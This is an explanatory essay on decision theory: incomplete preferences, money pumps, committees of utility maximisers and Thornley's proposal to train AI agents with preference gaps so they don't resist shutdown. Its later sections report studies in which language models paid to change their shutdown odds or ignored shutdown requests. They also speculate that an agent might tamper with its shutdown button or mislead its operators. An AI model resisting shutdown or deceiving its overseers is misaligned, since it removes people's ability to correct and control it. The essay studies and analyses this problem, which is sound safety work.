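Redescription is also awkward for defenders of money-pump arguments, because an agent with cyclic preferences can use it to escape in the same way. Gustafsson blocks that escape by arguing that it is irrational to care for its own sake about having been money-pumped, because once A is gone, the chance to keep it is a sunk cost.

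But if the difference in history doesn't count as a difference in outcome, then the agent's refusal of A− is a policy for choosing between options it can't rank, not a preference between outcomes. Such an agent has to decide by something other than its preferences, and a memory is at least as relevant to pizza as a coin toss. Attending to sunk costs is usually a mistake because it makes people act against what they now want, as when someone sits through a film they would rather leave because they paid for the ticket. The pizza agent doesn't prefer A− to B, so it gives up nothing it wants by letting its memory of A decide.

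Gustafsson discusses a similar policy of following a plan as long as you don't prefer to abandon it. He objects that if you don't prefer following the plan, it is hard to see what would be irrational about abandoning it. A defender of gaps can agree that abandoning it needn't be irrational, because the agent only needs to be rationally allowed to keep B and to know that it will.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson's agents seem to have no memory. But Gustafsson assumes only that lost options shouldn't affect what an agent chooses now, not that the agent forgets them. This assumption is convincing for an agent with cyclic preferences, which could avoid the loss only by refusing a last swap that it prefers to make. It is much less convincing for an agent with a preference gap, which can refuse the last swap without acting against any preference.

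## Forming a preference where there was none

People often choose a subject, a city or a career without preferring it to the alternative, and some years later wouldn't exchange it. Neither model covers this case, in which a gap in the person's preferences closes. In the changing-preferences model, the person always has a complete ranking, and in the incomplete-preferences model, the gap never closes.

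Write ≻₀ for a person's earlier strict preferences and ≻₁ for their later ones. The later preferences extend the earlier ones if two conditions hold:

- Whenever x ≻₀ y, it is still true that x ≻₁ y, and the person is still indifferent wherever they were indifferent before.
- At least one pair that formed a gap before has a ranking now.

A reversal is a pair for which x ≻₀ y but y ≻₁ x. If the pizza agent comes to prefer mushroom to pepperoni and nothing else changes, its preferences have been through an extension. If it comes to prefer plain cheese to pepperoni, that is a reversal. (A preference can also fade into a gap, as when someone who used to prefer tea to coffee no longer knows. This is neither.)

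An extension can add one preference without adding a closely related one. The agent may come to prefer mushroom to ordinary pepperoni while still having no preference between mushroom and pepperoni with extra slices. But if its preferences are transitive and it prefers the pizza with extra slices to the ordinary one, it can't prefer mushroom to the pizza with extra slices without also preferring mushroom to the ordinary one.

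In the unanimity representation, an agent extends its preferences by dropping utility functions from the set U. The remaining functions still agree wherever the full set agreed, and they may agree on more. Suppose the commuter who valued an hour's driving at between $10 and $40 decides that the figure is at least $30. They keep every preference they had, and they now also prefer their current job to one that pays $25 a day more for the extra hour.

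Extension combines the two models, because the agent's preferences are incomplete at first and change later. It also suggests another way to read the pizza agent's two orderings, since each completes the same incomplete ordering. Perhaps the agent had a gap in its preferences while it had the cheese pizza, and getting the pepperoni pizza closed that gap.

We can test this by replacing the agent's pepperoni pizza with a mushroom one. If the agent has a gap and practises status quo maintenance, it will keep the mushroom. It will also keep the mushroom if it grows attached to whatever it holds, because its preference will have reversed. But if it formed a lasting preference for pepperoni, it will want to swap back.

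An agent that adds preferences without dropping or reversing any is hard to exploit. Suppose it makes a series of swaps and prefers what it gets each time. Its final preferences include all the earlier ones, so they rank every swap as an improvement. If they are also transitive, the agent ends up with something better than it started with, so it can't end up with its original pizza and a dollar less. The drifting agent lost money because its preference for A over B reversed. This argument doesn't cover swaps across a gap, for which the agent still needs a choice policy. Mandler's welfare objection is also weaker here, since no later judgement contradicts an earlier one.

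### Choosing a career

Raz's would-be lawyer had no preference between law and the clarinet. Suppose they went into law because that application was due first, and fifteen years later they say they prefer it. They may only mean that their options have changed, since they now have clients and haven't practised the clarinet for years. They may also have learned what the work is like. To find out whether they have formed a preference, we can ask which career they would choose if they could start again in either on equal terms, knowing only what they knew at twenty. They have formed a preference if they would choose law without hesitation, but have only been staying in the career they had if they would be as torn as before.

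The experiments in which choosing an item raised people's ratings of it suggest that the choice itself can have this effect. Whether the earlier decision also gives the lawyer a reason to stay is a separate question. If it doesn't, the lawyer can permissibly leave law for an orchestra, and later leave the orchestra for a job in law slightly worse than the original one. Together, these moves are single-souring, as in the pizza case.

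In a 2001 essay on intentions and incommensurable values, the philosopher John Broome denies that intending to do something is a reason to do it. If it were, we could give ourselves a reason to do something foolish just by deciding to do it. On his view, a decision rules out the combination of intending to become a lawyer and not doing what one believes this requires. A person can satisfy that requirement by going to law school or by giving up the intention. The two careers stay unranked throughout, and the intention works much like a choice policy.

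Ruth Chang thinks that when the reasons the options provide don't settle a choice, we can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. Chang describes such options as "on a par" rather than incomparable, but they pass the same small-improvement test. The new reasons count only where the others leave the matter open, so committing to a clearly worse option doesn't make it the better choice. In the terms used here, a commitment can extend a person's preferences but can't reverse them.

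Chang also distinguishes committing from merely picking. Someone who went into law because a deadline forced them to choose hasn't committed to it, and may practise for decades without forming a preference for it. This seems true to life, but it is less clear that commitments stop people from switching back and forth between options. If a lawyer can create a reason at will by committing, they can presumably withdraw it at will too, which would make them no safer than someone with one of Broome's intentions. Broome's account fits a lawyer who would be torn again if their firm closed, whereas Chang's fits one who would go straight back to law.

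### David and John's contract

An agent might also fill its gaps on purpose, because it would do better without them. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents have this incentive. Its example involves two diners, David and John, who share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

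Either of them can veto a swap. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't rank anchovy against either.

Suppose David and John are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will get one offer to trade. If they have mushroom, the offer is anchovy, which John vetoes. If they have anchovy, the offer is pepperoni, which David vetoes. So they always keep what they started with, and on average David gets 2 and John gets 1.5. Now suppose they agree to waive both vetoes before they know which pizza they will start with. They then trade mushroom for anchovy, or anchovy for pepperoni, so David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

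This agreement doesn't always suit both of them. If they start with mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy three-quarters of the time, waiving both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, because he gives up anchovy three times as often as he gains it. They can solve this by randomising, with John always waiving his veto and David waiving his with probability 1/3. They then gain an anchovy pizza a quarter of the time and lose one a quarter of the time (1/3 of 3/4), so they have anchovy as often as before, but they have pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

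With these utilities, both would gain from any probability between 1/6 and 2/3, so they have something to bargain over. But a probability of 1/3 would suit them both no matter how strongly they felt about anchovy, as long as each preferred pepperoni to mushroom.

The same method works whenever an agent prefers B to A and can't rank C against either, which is the pattern that the small-improvement test looks for. The agent ends up with C more often if it becomes more willing to swap A for C, and less often if it becomes more willing to swap C for B. Some pair of probabilities for these swaps therefore keeps the chance of C the same and shifts some of the chance of A to B. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that agents will tend to form the missing preferences, by contract or by changing themselves, until a utility function describes them.

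Both results of David and John's random draw fit that conclusion. If David's waiver applies, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If it doesn't, they still can't rank pepperoni against anchovy, but they now prefer both to mushroom, and a utility function can give the two the same number without contradicting any other preference. The contract keeps every preference that David and John shared, so it is an extension of those preferences. The argument also works if David and John are two utility functions belonging to one agent. The contract improves the agent's prospects on both, so the agent definitely prefers it.

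Wentworth, who wrote the essay with David Lorell, came to the question through financial markets. If traders' joint preferences have gaps, someone could arrange the missing contracts and take a share of the gains. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask why economists who think no single utility function describes a market haven't gotten rich this way.

### What the contract assumes

David and John look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. For example, John vetoes anchovy even if someone is certain to offer pepperoni next. The essay acknowledges this inconsistency but points out that a short-sighted agent could behave this way if a far-sighted designer, or evolution, had shaped its preferences in advance. If David and John also looked ahead while trading, they would value each pizza partly for what they could exchange it for. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas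 for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza would be worth a lot early in the evening and less as time ran out. The contract would then have to specify a policy instead of a ranking.

They also need similar beliefs about what they will start with. Suppose David thinks there is a 90% chance they will start with anchovy, while John thinks there is a 50% chance. David then gains only if he waives his veto less than about 22% as often as John does, while John gains only if David waives his more than 50% as often. No contract of this form benefits them both, although one with an added bet or some insurance might.

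The contract also has to bind them, because once David has an anchovy pizza and is offered pepperoni, he would do better to veto the swap. This is less of a problem for a single agent. Once it has anchovy, it has no preference about swapping, so keeping the agreement doesn't require it to act against its preferences.

Thornley's main reply is that the argument considers only one choice policy. Refusing any swap that is worse according to even one utility function amounts to status quo maintenance, which already fails in single-sweetening. An agent that chooses among whole plans will swap mushroom for anchovy if it knows it can then swap anchovy for pepperoni, and it gets the improvement without filling any gap in its preferences. An agent that looks ahead can therefore avoid the loss by planning, and one that doesn't won't notice what it has missed, so neither has a reason to change its preferences.

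Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which offers they will get. Thornley responds that an agent can plan with probabilities, as the pizza agent did when it wasn't sure that anyone would offer extra slices. This also works in David and John's example if the agent plans before it knows which pizza it has. With even odds, accepting both swaps is better on both utility functions than refusing both, so an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality won't refuse both. But if the agent starts planning when it already has mushroom and the only offer still to come is anchovy, no available plan is a definite improvement on keeping the mushroom.

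The argument has more force for a far-sighted designer who is building a short-sighted agent. Even then, it isn't obvious which preference to give the agent. Thornley gives an example in which the agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an improved A, and half the time, choosing A would have led to an improved B. The agent misses an improvement with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 whatever p is, so making it always choose A or always choose B doesn't help. If the first case came up 60% of the time, always choosing B would reduce the probability of missing an improvement to 40%. Making the agent look ahead would reduce it to zero.

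On balance, the contract argument shows that whatever shapes a less competent agent, including the training of an AI system, may favour filling gaps in the agent's preferences, but not that a competent agent has to fill them.

### Acting as if complete

Even if an agent never decides to fill the gaps in its preferences, repeated choices might have the same effect. An agent that refuses anything worse than what it has already turned down has fewer acceptable options after each choice. After enough choices, it might behave like an agent with complete preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this trammelling and examines how far it can go.

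Petersen first considers an agent that knows what might happen and how likely it is. The agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and follows it. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred the hay.

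Surprises make things harder, because the agent may have to choose between options that its plan never covered. Here Petersen proves some limits. They assume transitive preferences and no chance events:

- If a surprise brings new routes to the same outcomes but no new outcomes, no trammelling occurs.
- If it brings new outcomes, the agent's choice stays open among any available options that it can't rank against one another, as long as none of them is worse than something it has encountered before.
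- If the outcomes fall into separate classes, with every pair ranked or equal inside a class and no pair ranked across classes, there are always at least as many outcomes that the agent can choose among freely as there are classes.

Suppose one class contains worse, ordinary and better pepperoni pizzas, and another contains the same three grades of mushroom pizza. An agent that has turned down ordinary pepperoni can no longer choose worse pepperoni, so it has to take ordinary mushroom if that is the alternative. But it can choose freely between better pepperoni and better mushroom, however many choices it has made.

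The last result applies only where no improvement, however large, would settle the choice. The original pizza agent doesn't meet this condition. It ranks the pizza with both toppings above pepperoni and above mushroom, so its options don't fall into separate classes. The careers don't either, since a good enough offer from an orchestra would beat a dull job in law.

Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent completes its preferences at the start, when it picks a plan, and that for practical purposes what it does matters more than what it might have done. Petersen replied that the agent still finds its other options acceptable, so it wouldn't mind a shift in probability from one to another. We could test this by improving the water slightly while the mule is walking to the hay. A mule that prefers hay by more than this improvement will keep going, whereas one that is only following a plan may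 reconsider, because its preferences permit either choice. But if the second mule always keeps to its plan, we can't distinguish the two by their behavior.

### Gaps between long and short lives

Wentworth and Petersen were discussing Thornley's proposal to train AI agents to have gaps in their preferences so that they won't resist being shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes Thornley's aim as an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

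Thornley uses "trajectory" to mean everything an agent does and encounters until shutdown. He proposes that agents have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent would prefer doing a good job to doing a bad one in the same amount of time, but it would have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however good or bad either was.

Indifference between a short trajectory and a long one wouldn't be enough, because if the agent's preferences are complete, a small improvement to the long one gives it a reason to delay shutdown, and a small improvement to the short one gives it a reason to hasten shutdown. An agent with a preferential gap between the two still has no preference after either change. In Thornley's proposal, unlike in the pizza agent's case, this holds however large the improvement is. Trajectories of different lengths therefore form separate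 classes of the kind that Petersen's last result requires, provided that, for any two trajectories of the same length, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers x to y if it would always choose x, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. On this definition, an agent that still chooses at random after one option is slightly improved has a gap in its preferences.

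Together with some other conditions, these preferences imply what Thornley calls Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely and another less likely. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) test language models for this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In one of their questions, a model has to summarise a legal case. It has a 65% chance of being shut down after 60,000 steps, in which case its summary would score 3 out of 10, and a 35% chance of being shut down after 110,000 steps, in which case it would score 9. The model can spend time on a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75%, but the summary would then score only 1 or 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, so an agent that maximised expected score would write it. A neutral agent wouldn't, because the script makes the summary worse at either length.

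### Could the agent fill these gaps?

If the agent later formed a preference for longer trajectories, it could keep all the goals that made it useful and also gain a reason to resist shutdown. The agent would have little reason of its own to prevent this. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to protect that preference, because it might otherwise choose y later. An agent with no preference between them loses nothing, by its present preferences, if it later always chooses x. Thornley has called this a serious limitation. One possible remedy is to train the agent to want to keep its pattern of preferences, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

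Thornley's main defence relies on the difference between extending preferences and reversing them. Resisting shutdown normally takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its work. If so, resistance gives a worse result at every length, just like the script, and a neutral agent already has a definite preference against it. To become willing to resist, the agent would have to reverse that preference, which it can't do just by filling a gap.

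In fact, no expected-utility function agrees with all the preferences of a neutral agent if its work can have enough grades of quality. Suppose trajectories of each length can score from 1 to 4. Compare two gambles:

- The first almost certainly gives a short trajectory scoring 2, with a tiny chance of a long one scoring 4.
- The second almost certainly gives a long trajectory scoring 3, with a tiny chance of a short one scoring 1.

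The first gamble is better at each length, so the neutral agent chooses it, however tiny the chances are. An expected-utility function that matched this choice would have to assign short-2 at least as much utility as long-3. If we swap "short" and "long" in the two gambles, the same reasoning shows that it would have to assign long-2 at least as much utility as short-3. But long-3 is better than long-2, so short-2 would be better than short-3, which is false. A neutral agent is therefore not a committee of expected-utility maximisers like David and John, and no contract that kept all its preferences could turn it into one.

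This defence protects only an agent that is already neutral, and training might not produce one. It also assumes that resisting shutdown always takes extra resources or effort. An agent with spare computing power might be able to interfere with its shutdown button without giving anything up, and misleading its operators might take less effort than telling them the truth. In such cases, the agent has no definite preference against resisting, and a newly formed preference for long trajectories could lead it to resist.

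### Training agents to have gaps

The training method rewards an agent for doing well given the length it chooses, but reduces the reward each time it chooses the same length again. The agent plays a series of rounds that look the same to it and can't see what it chose earlier, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best approach is to choose a length at random and then do as well as it can in that time. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. used this method to train simple agents that moved around a grid, and the agents learned to choose lengths at random and to do well in the time they chose.

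Cullen and colleagues applied it to more capable agents and to language models. In October 2026, they reported that the order of the options explained part of their earlier language-model results. They repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* now gives results for four models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, it measures how randomly they choose between two lengths, where 1 means they choose each half the time. On tasks unlike those in training, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88, while models with ordinary training scored less than 0.06. They almost always picked the better piece of work for the length they chose. The agents in grids scored about 0.75 for randomness. In new grids, they also collected 11% to 17% more of what was available in the time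 they chose than agents with ordinary training.

The questions about paying to influence shutdown are a harder test, because the models' training contained nothing like them. The models chose to pay 5 to 20 percentage points less often than after ordinary training, and 17 to 27 points less often when paying brought only a small benefit. This is some evidence that training a model to choose randomly between lengths also makes it less willing to pay to change them, which the proposal needs to be true. But the effect is only partial, and the models were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns, so we don't know how they would behave as working agents.

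Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, an agent in a grid has two steps, but can press a button to get three more and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral agent does so only half the time, and this would be true even if the extra steps were worth a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves this out, since it compares an agent only with the best it could have done in the time it chose.

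The loss may be smaller in practice, because agents can seldom choose with certainty when they will be shut down. A neutral agent whose actions affect only the odds does its best at each length rather than choosing at random, and it sacrifices nothing for better odds. It still loses something, such as the 0.4 points of expected score in the legal example, and an agent that ought to protect itself to finish important work would lose more. Thorstad also doubts that the loss is worth accepting, because he thinks the usual arguments that AI agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe need much stronger assumptions than their defenders have supplied.

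Current models sometimes fail to stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of seven models' possible tasks and gave the models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the type of task. The highest failure rate for a single model was 11.7%, and no model complied every time. When the models gave reasons, they often said that the request looked suspicious or that the task came first. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. Neutrality alone might not prevent these failures, because refusing a request is different from giving something up to change the odds of shutdown. Thornley's proposal would also need to train agents to stop when asked.

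## What kind of agent is it?

The pizza agent keeps pepperoni when offered mushroom and keeps mushroom when offered pepperoni, even if the pizza on offer has a few extra slices. We can describe such an agent in at least five ways. Descriptions that imply the same swaps can still differ on what the agent wants, and one description fits any behaviour unless we restrict that description.

| Description | What it requires | What would rule it out |
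|---|---|---|
| Maximiser over outcomes | One complete ranking of the pizzas | Refusing to swap in either direction, even for a slightly improved pizza |
| Maximiser over histories | One complete ranking of whole histories, including how the agent got its pizza | Nothing, unless we limit which differences between histories count |
| One agent with gaps | A fixed ranking that leaves some pairs of pizzas unranked, plus a choice policy | Reversing a definite preference |
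| Committee | Several fixed utility functions, plus a rule that every member must agree to a swap | Reversing a definite preference, or swapping in a circle |
| Succession of agents | A complete ranking for each time or endowment, plus a law that selects one | Having a gap at a single moment |

The agent turns down even the pizza with extra slices, which rules out the first description. The last description is the changing-preferences model, which we can test by letting the agent choose while it holds neither topping.

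### Putting the past into the outcome

A maximiser over histories has an ordinary utility function, but over whole histories instead of pizzas. Suppose it assigns 0 to keeping the cheese pizza, 2 to getting a single topping and keeping it, 1 to having traded one topping for the other, and 4 to ending up with both. The agent will give up cheese for either topping. It will then refuse to trade pepperoni for mushroom, or vice versa, because either trade would lower its utility from 2 to 1. It will still refuse if the offer includes extra slices that add only 0.1. A single complete, unchanging ranking therefore explains all these choices.

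Sometimes this is plainly the right way to describe a choice. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) repeats an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest picks one of two desserts and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle if we list only the fruit, but not if we count "taking the bigger apple and leaving my host the smaller one" as a separate outcome.

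But the same method works for any agent. If we give 1 to every history in which the agent makes exactly the choices it would in fact make, and 0 to every other history, the agent maximises utility whatever it does. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses a version of this argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in which even a creature that only twitches maximises some utility function. So does an agent that pays to swap in a circle. People also sometimes have good reasons to pay for a round trip. AI Impacts gives the example of airline passengers, who pay to end up back where they started and don't mind, because they wanted the trip.

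The philosopher John Broome argued in 1991 that without a limit on such redescription, the demand for transitive preferences is empty. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice's defence is that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Mamou describes two limits that Broome proposes. The first, which Gustafsson also uses, counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but requires indifference between them where nothing justifies a preference.

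Either limit excludes the utility function above, unless there is a reason to care whether one's pepperoni pizza arrived first or came from a swap. But both limits imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, however well they fit with a person's other preferences. Followers of David Hume deny this because they think reason can require only consistency. Broome concludes that Hume's followers can't keep transitivity as a real constraint on what people choose.

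James Dreier suggested a milder limit in 1996, based on whether the person cares about the distinction. If Maurice hasn't noticed his cycle, or has noticed it but doesn't care which alternative he is turning down, his preferences are irrational. One sign that he cares would be preferring to stay at home, when the alternative is Rome, over going mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, so he has to imagine it.

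Mamou objects that some people who seem just as reasonable fail this test. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she prefers Rome to the mountains. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she feels homesick. She would still choose skiing over staying at home when the alternative was Rome, so she fails the test. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that the list of outcomes captures everything the agent cares about, and that we need a separate theory of when it does.

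We can get some evidence about the pizza agent by offering it two routes to the same pizza. Suppose it has cheese and must commit now either to getting pepperoni directly, or to getting mushroom first and then trading it for pepperoni, plus 50 cents. According to the utility function above, the direct route is worth 2 and the other is worth 1, so the agent should turn down the 50 cents unless money matters a great deal to it. If it takes the money, it doesn't seem to mind having swapped. We could still write a new utility function to fit that choice, but only so that we could keep describing the agent with one.

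An agent's history can also affect its preferences without being something it has preferences about. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, says that welfare economists have confused the two in theories of endogenous preferences, which are preferences shaped partly by people's circumstances. Someone may prefer spicy food because they grew up eating it, without having any preference about where they grew up. Similarly, getting a pepperoni pizza might cause the agent to prefer pepperoni without making it care which pizza came first. If so, the agent's history belongs in the law for how its preferences change, not in the description of the outcomes.

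### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Wentworth has shown that a committee can represent any agent with finitely many options and no cycles in its preferences. In the pizza case, we can give each pizza a pair of coordinates, the first for pepperoni and the second for mushroom:

- cheese is at (0, 0);
- pepperoni is at (1, 0);
- mushroom is at (0, 1);
- the pizza with both toppings is at (1, 1).

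Each coordinate is one member's utility. Members veto any swap that lowers their own utility, and the committee swaps only if nobody vetoes and somebody gains. The committee will swap cheese for pepperoni because this raises the pepperoni lover's utility, the first coordinate, and doesn't change the mushroom lover's. The pepperoni lover vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom because it would lower their utility from 1 to 0, and the mushroom lover vetoes the reverse.

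To see why this works in general, say that an agent prefers y to x if a chain of accepted swaps leads from x to y. If there are no cycles, we can arrange the options in a line so that y comes after x whenever the agent prefers y to x. If the agent can't rank x and y, one such line puts x before y and another puts y before x. For each line, we create a committee member who gives each option a utility equal to its position in that line. All the members share the agent's preferences, and at least two of them disagree about any pair the agent can't rank.

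The order dimension is the smallest number of members that can represent the agent's preferences. The pizza agent's is 2, because a single member would either rank pepperoni against mushroom or be indifferent between them. More gaps don't always require more members. If an agent can't rank any of ten pizzas against any other, two members with exactly opposite rankings are enough. But if three toppings are available in any combination, and the agent accepts only swaps that add toppings without removing any, it needs three members. An agent with infinitely many options may need infinitely many members.

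The result holds only if we count a chain of swaps as a preference. The agent described earlier accepts two trades in a row but refuses the direct one. Its trades contain no cycles, but a committee whose members all gain from both steps would also accept the direct trade. So a committee can predict every swap only if the accepted trades are transitive as well as free of cycles.

The result also covers only choices without risk. Wentworth left open whether a committee of expected-utility maximisers can represent every agent that faces gambles and doesn't waste resources. The theorem of Dubra and colleagues covers many such agents, but not the neutral agents in Thornley's shutdown proposal.

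### Does the committee exist?

A committee of utility maximisers isn't automatically safe from exploitation. Suppose three friends share a pizza and decide by majority vote:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Ben | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
| Cal | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom |

If they have pepperoni, Ben and Cal vote to pay for anchovy. Ana and Ben then vote to pay for mushroom, and Ana and Cal vote to pay for pepperoni. The friends have paid three times to get their original pizza back, although each of them has consistent preferences. If each had a veto, they would have kept the pepperoni. Wentworth's committee therefore gets its protection from the veto, which is another form of status quo maintenance. A single agent with gaps in its preferences would have the same protection if it followed the same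 policy.

We also can't work out who the members are from the agent's swaps. If the pizza committee gained a third member who likes both toppings equally, it would make all the same swaps. We needed a range of utility functions to represent the commuter with no exact value for an hour's driving, but this doesn't mean that each function is a separate part of the commuter that favors its own value.

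In a household, by contrast, the members are real and we can check what each one does. If the pepperoni lover moves out, the household should start trading pepperoni for mushroom. Wentworth suggests people might be like this inside. He thinks a detailed enough brain scan would more likely show several optimisers negotiating with one another than a single one.

His argument for real parts is about evolution. If an organism consists of subagents with vetoes, a mutation that changes what one of them wants still leaves an organism that doesn't waste resources returning to where it started. In most other designs, a random change would probably create some waste. Evolution could therefore improve such an organism step by step without passing through wasteful designs. This is a weak reason to look for subagents, because a mutation could also change the voting rule. A checklist, whose items aren't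 agents, would also have the same advantage if the organism refused any change that made things worse on even one item.

One could reply that a description needs only to predict well. When we take what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, we treat something as having beliefs and goals because this helps us predict it. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) finds the stance increasingly useful for AI agents, but also wants definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough for us to measure them. By that standard, we would have good evidence of a subagent if we could find it inside a system, change its preferences and correctly predict which vetoes disappear.

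### Hidden state

Some agents seem to reverse their preferences depending on how they arrived. Wentworth's example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when arriving from Washington DC, but Boston to New York when arriving from Philadelphia. If we list only the cities, these preferences form a cycle. Wentworth removes the cycle by adding hidden state, a fact about the agent that an observer doesn't see. New York then becomes two states, "New York, from DC" and "New York, from Philadelphia".

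The crucial step is his claim that the traveller can't have a preference between these two states, because no route leads directly from one to the other. This doesn't follow. A traveller who came through Philadelphia may wish they had come through DC, where they could have visited a friend. They might have paid extra for that route when buying the ticket. They still have this preference in New York, even though they can no longer act on it.

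If we split only New York, the preferences in the example imply a ranking of its two versions. The traveller prefers "New York, from DC" to Boston, and Boston to "New York, from Philadelphia". By transitivity, they prefer the first version of New York to the second. To leave the two unranked, we have to split Boston as well, so that each route has its own pair of cities and no preference links the two pairs.

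The traveller can't swap one New York for the other because no route connects them, so leaving the pair unranked won't lead to a wrong prediction about swaps. But a preferential gap requires more than the absence of a swap. The pizza agent could trade pepperoni for mushroom and declines, even when we add a few slices to the offer. The traveller has no such trade to decline, because it would require a different past.

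Hidden state has the same problem as utility over histories. If a state records everything that has happened, no state ever occurs twice, so no agent can have a cycle. An agent that pays one unit for each of three swaps starts in the state "A, having paid nothing" and finishes in the state "A, having paid three units". Those are different states, so a committee can represent the agent. Wentworth accepts a milder case, an agent that notices when it has gone in a circle and then stops. He counts this agent as a committee because its memory of the circle is hidden state.

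To make hidden state testable, we need to say in advance what it is and when it takes the same value again. Perhaps the traveller's preference depends on how tired they are, and the trip from Philadelphia is more tiring. We could let them rest and see whether they then prefer New York. If they are equally rested after both trips and still choose differently, tiredness isn't the explanation.

### Markets and representative agents

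Wentworth's main example of hidden state is a financial market, where the hidden state is how wealth is divided among the traders. Suppose Ann and Bo have $100 each. Ann always keeps 80% of her money in shares, Bo keeps 20% of his, and neither is rich enough to affect prices. They bet $50 on a football match. If Ann wins, she has $150 and Bo has $50, so together they hold $130 in shares. If Bo wins, they hold $70. Their total wealth and the prices are the same in both cases, but how much the pair wants to hold in shares depends on who won the bet.

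The pair won't undo the result either, because the winner would veto giving the money back. The winner could hand over $50 but refuses, so the absence of a swap reflects what the members of this small market want. In the traveller's case, no swap is possible in New York, whatever the traveller wants, because nobody can change the past.

Economists often simplify an economy by treating it as one person, a representative agent. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) reviews when this is legitimate. In 1953, William Gorman showed that for an economy's total demand to depend only on prices and total income, and not on who has the income, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way. Ann puts 80 cents of an extra dollar into shares and Bo puts in 20, so they don't meet this condition.

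Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that a group's total demand can violate the weak axiom of revealed preference even if every individual's demand satisfies it. Roughly, the axiom is that someone who buys x when they could have afforded y won't buy y when they could still afford x. A group that violates it isn't behaving like one consumer with a fixed and complete ranking.

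Jackson and Yariv ask instead whether one agent with the same kind of utility function as the individuals can stand in for them. They require that the agent's utility from the average holding equal the weighted average of everyone's utilities. Suppose each person's utility from x apples is the square root of x. If two people have two apples each, their average utility is about 1.41. If one has four apples and the other has none, it is 1. The average holding is two apples in both cases, so no function of the average holding can equal the average utility in both. Jackson and Yariv prove that only utility functions that are linear in the goods meet their requirement, and that people's functions can differ only by a constant. Economists rarely use such functions because they leave out diminishing returns.

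These results don't all support Wentworth's claim that markets lack a utility function. In one of Jackson and Yariv's examples, the people sharing a reward all have constant relative risk aversion (their attitude to risking a given share of the reward doesn't depend on its size), but some dislike risk more than others. The sum of their utilities doesn't have constant relative risk aversion, so the group has no representative agent of the same kind. The sum still assigns a number to every reward, though, so it ranks them all. A group can therefore have complete preferences without a representative agent in Jackson and Yariv's sense. *Why Not Subagents?* uses "representative agent" more broadly, for any single utility maximiser that summarises a market's preferences.

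The Ann and Bo case and the results on total demand come closer to supporting Wentworth's claim, since they show that prices and total wealth may not determine what a group wants. But both assume that people only buy and sell. Wentworth later argued that traders would also write contracts, which would tend to fill the gaps in a market's preferences.

### Must a capable AI maximise expected utility?

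Some arguments about the dangers of AI assume that a sufficiently capable system will maximise expected utility, the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. People who make these arguments often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any other system would pursue dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley replies that no theorem proves this.

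The best-known candidate is the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It says that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- They are complete.
- They are transitive.
- They satisfy independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers any gamble with X as a possible prize to the same gamble with Y in its place.
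- They satisfy continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers Y to a gamble between X and Z when X is unlikely enough, and prefers the gamble when X is likely enough.

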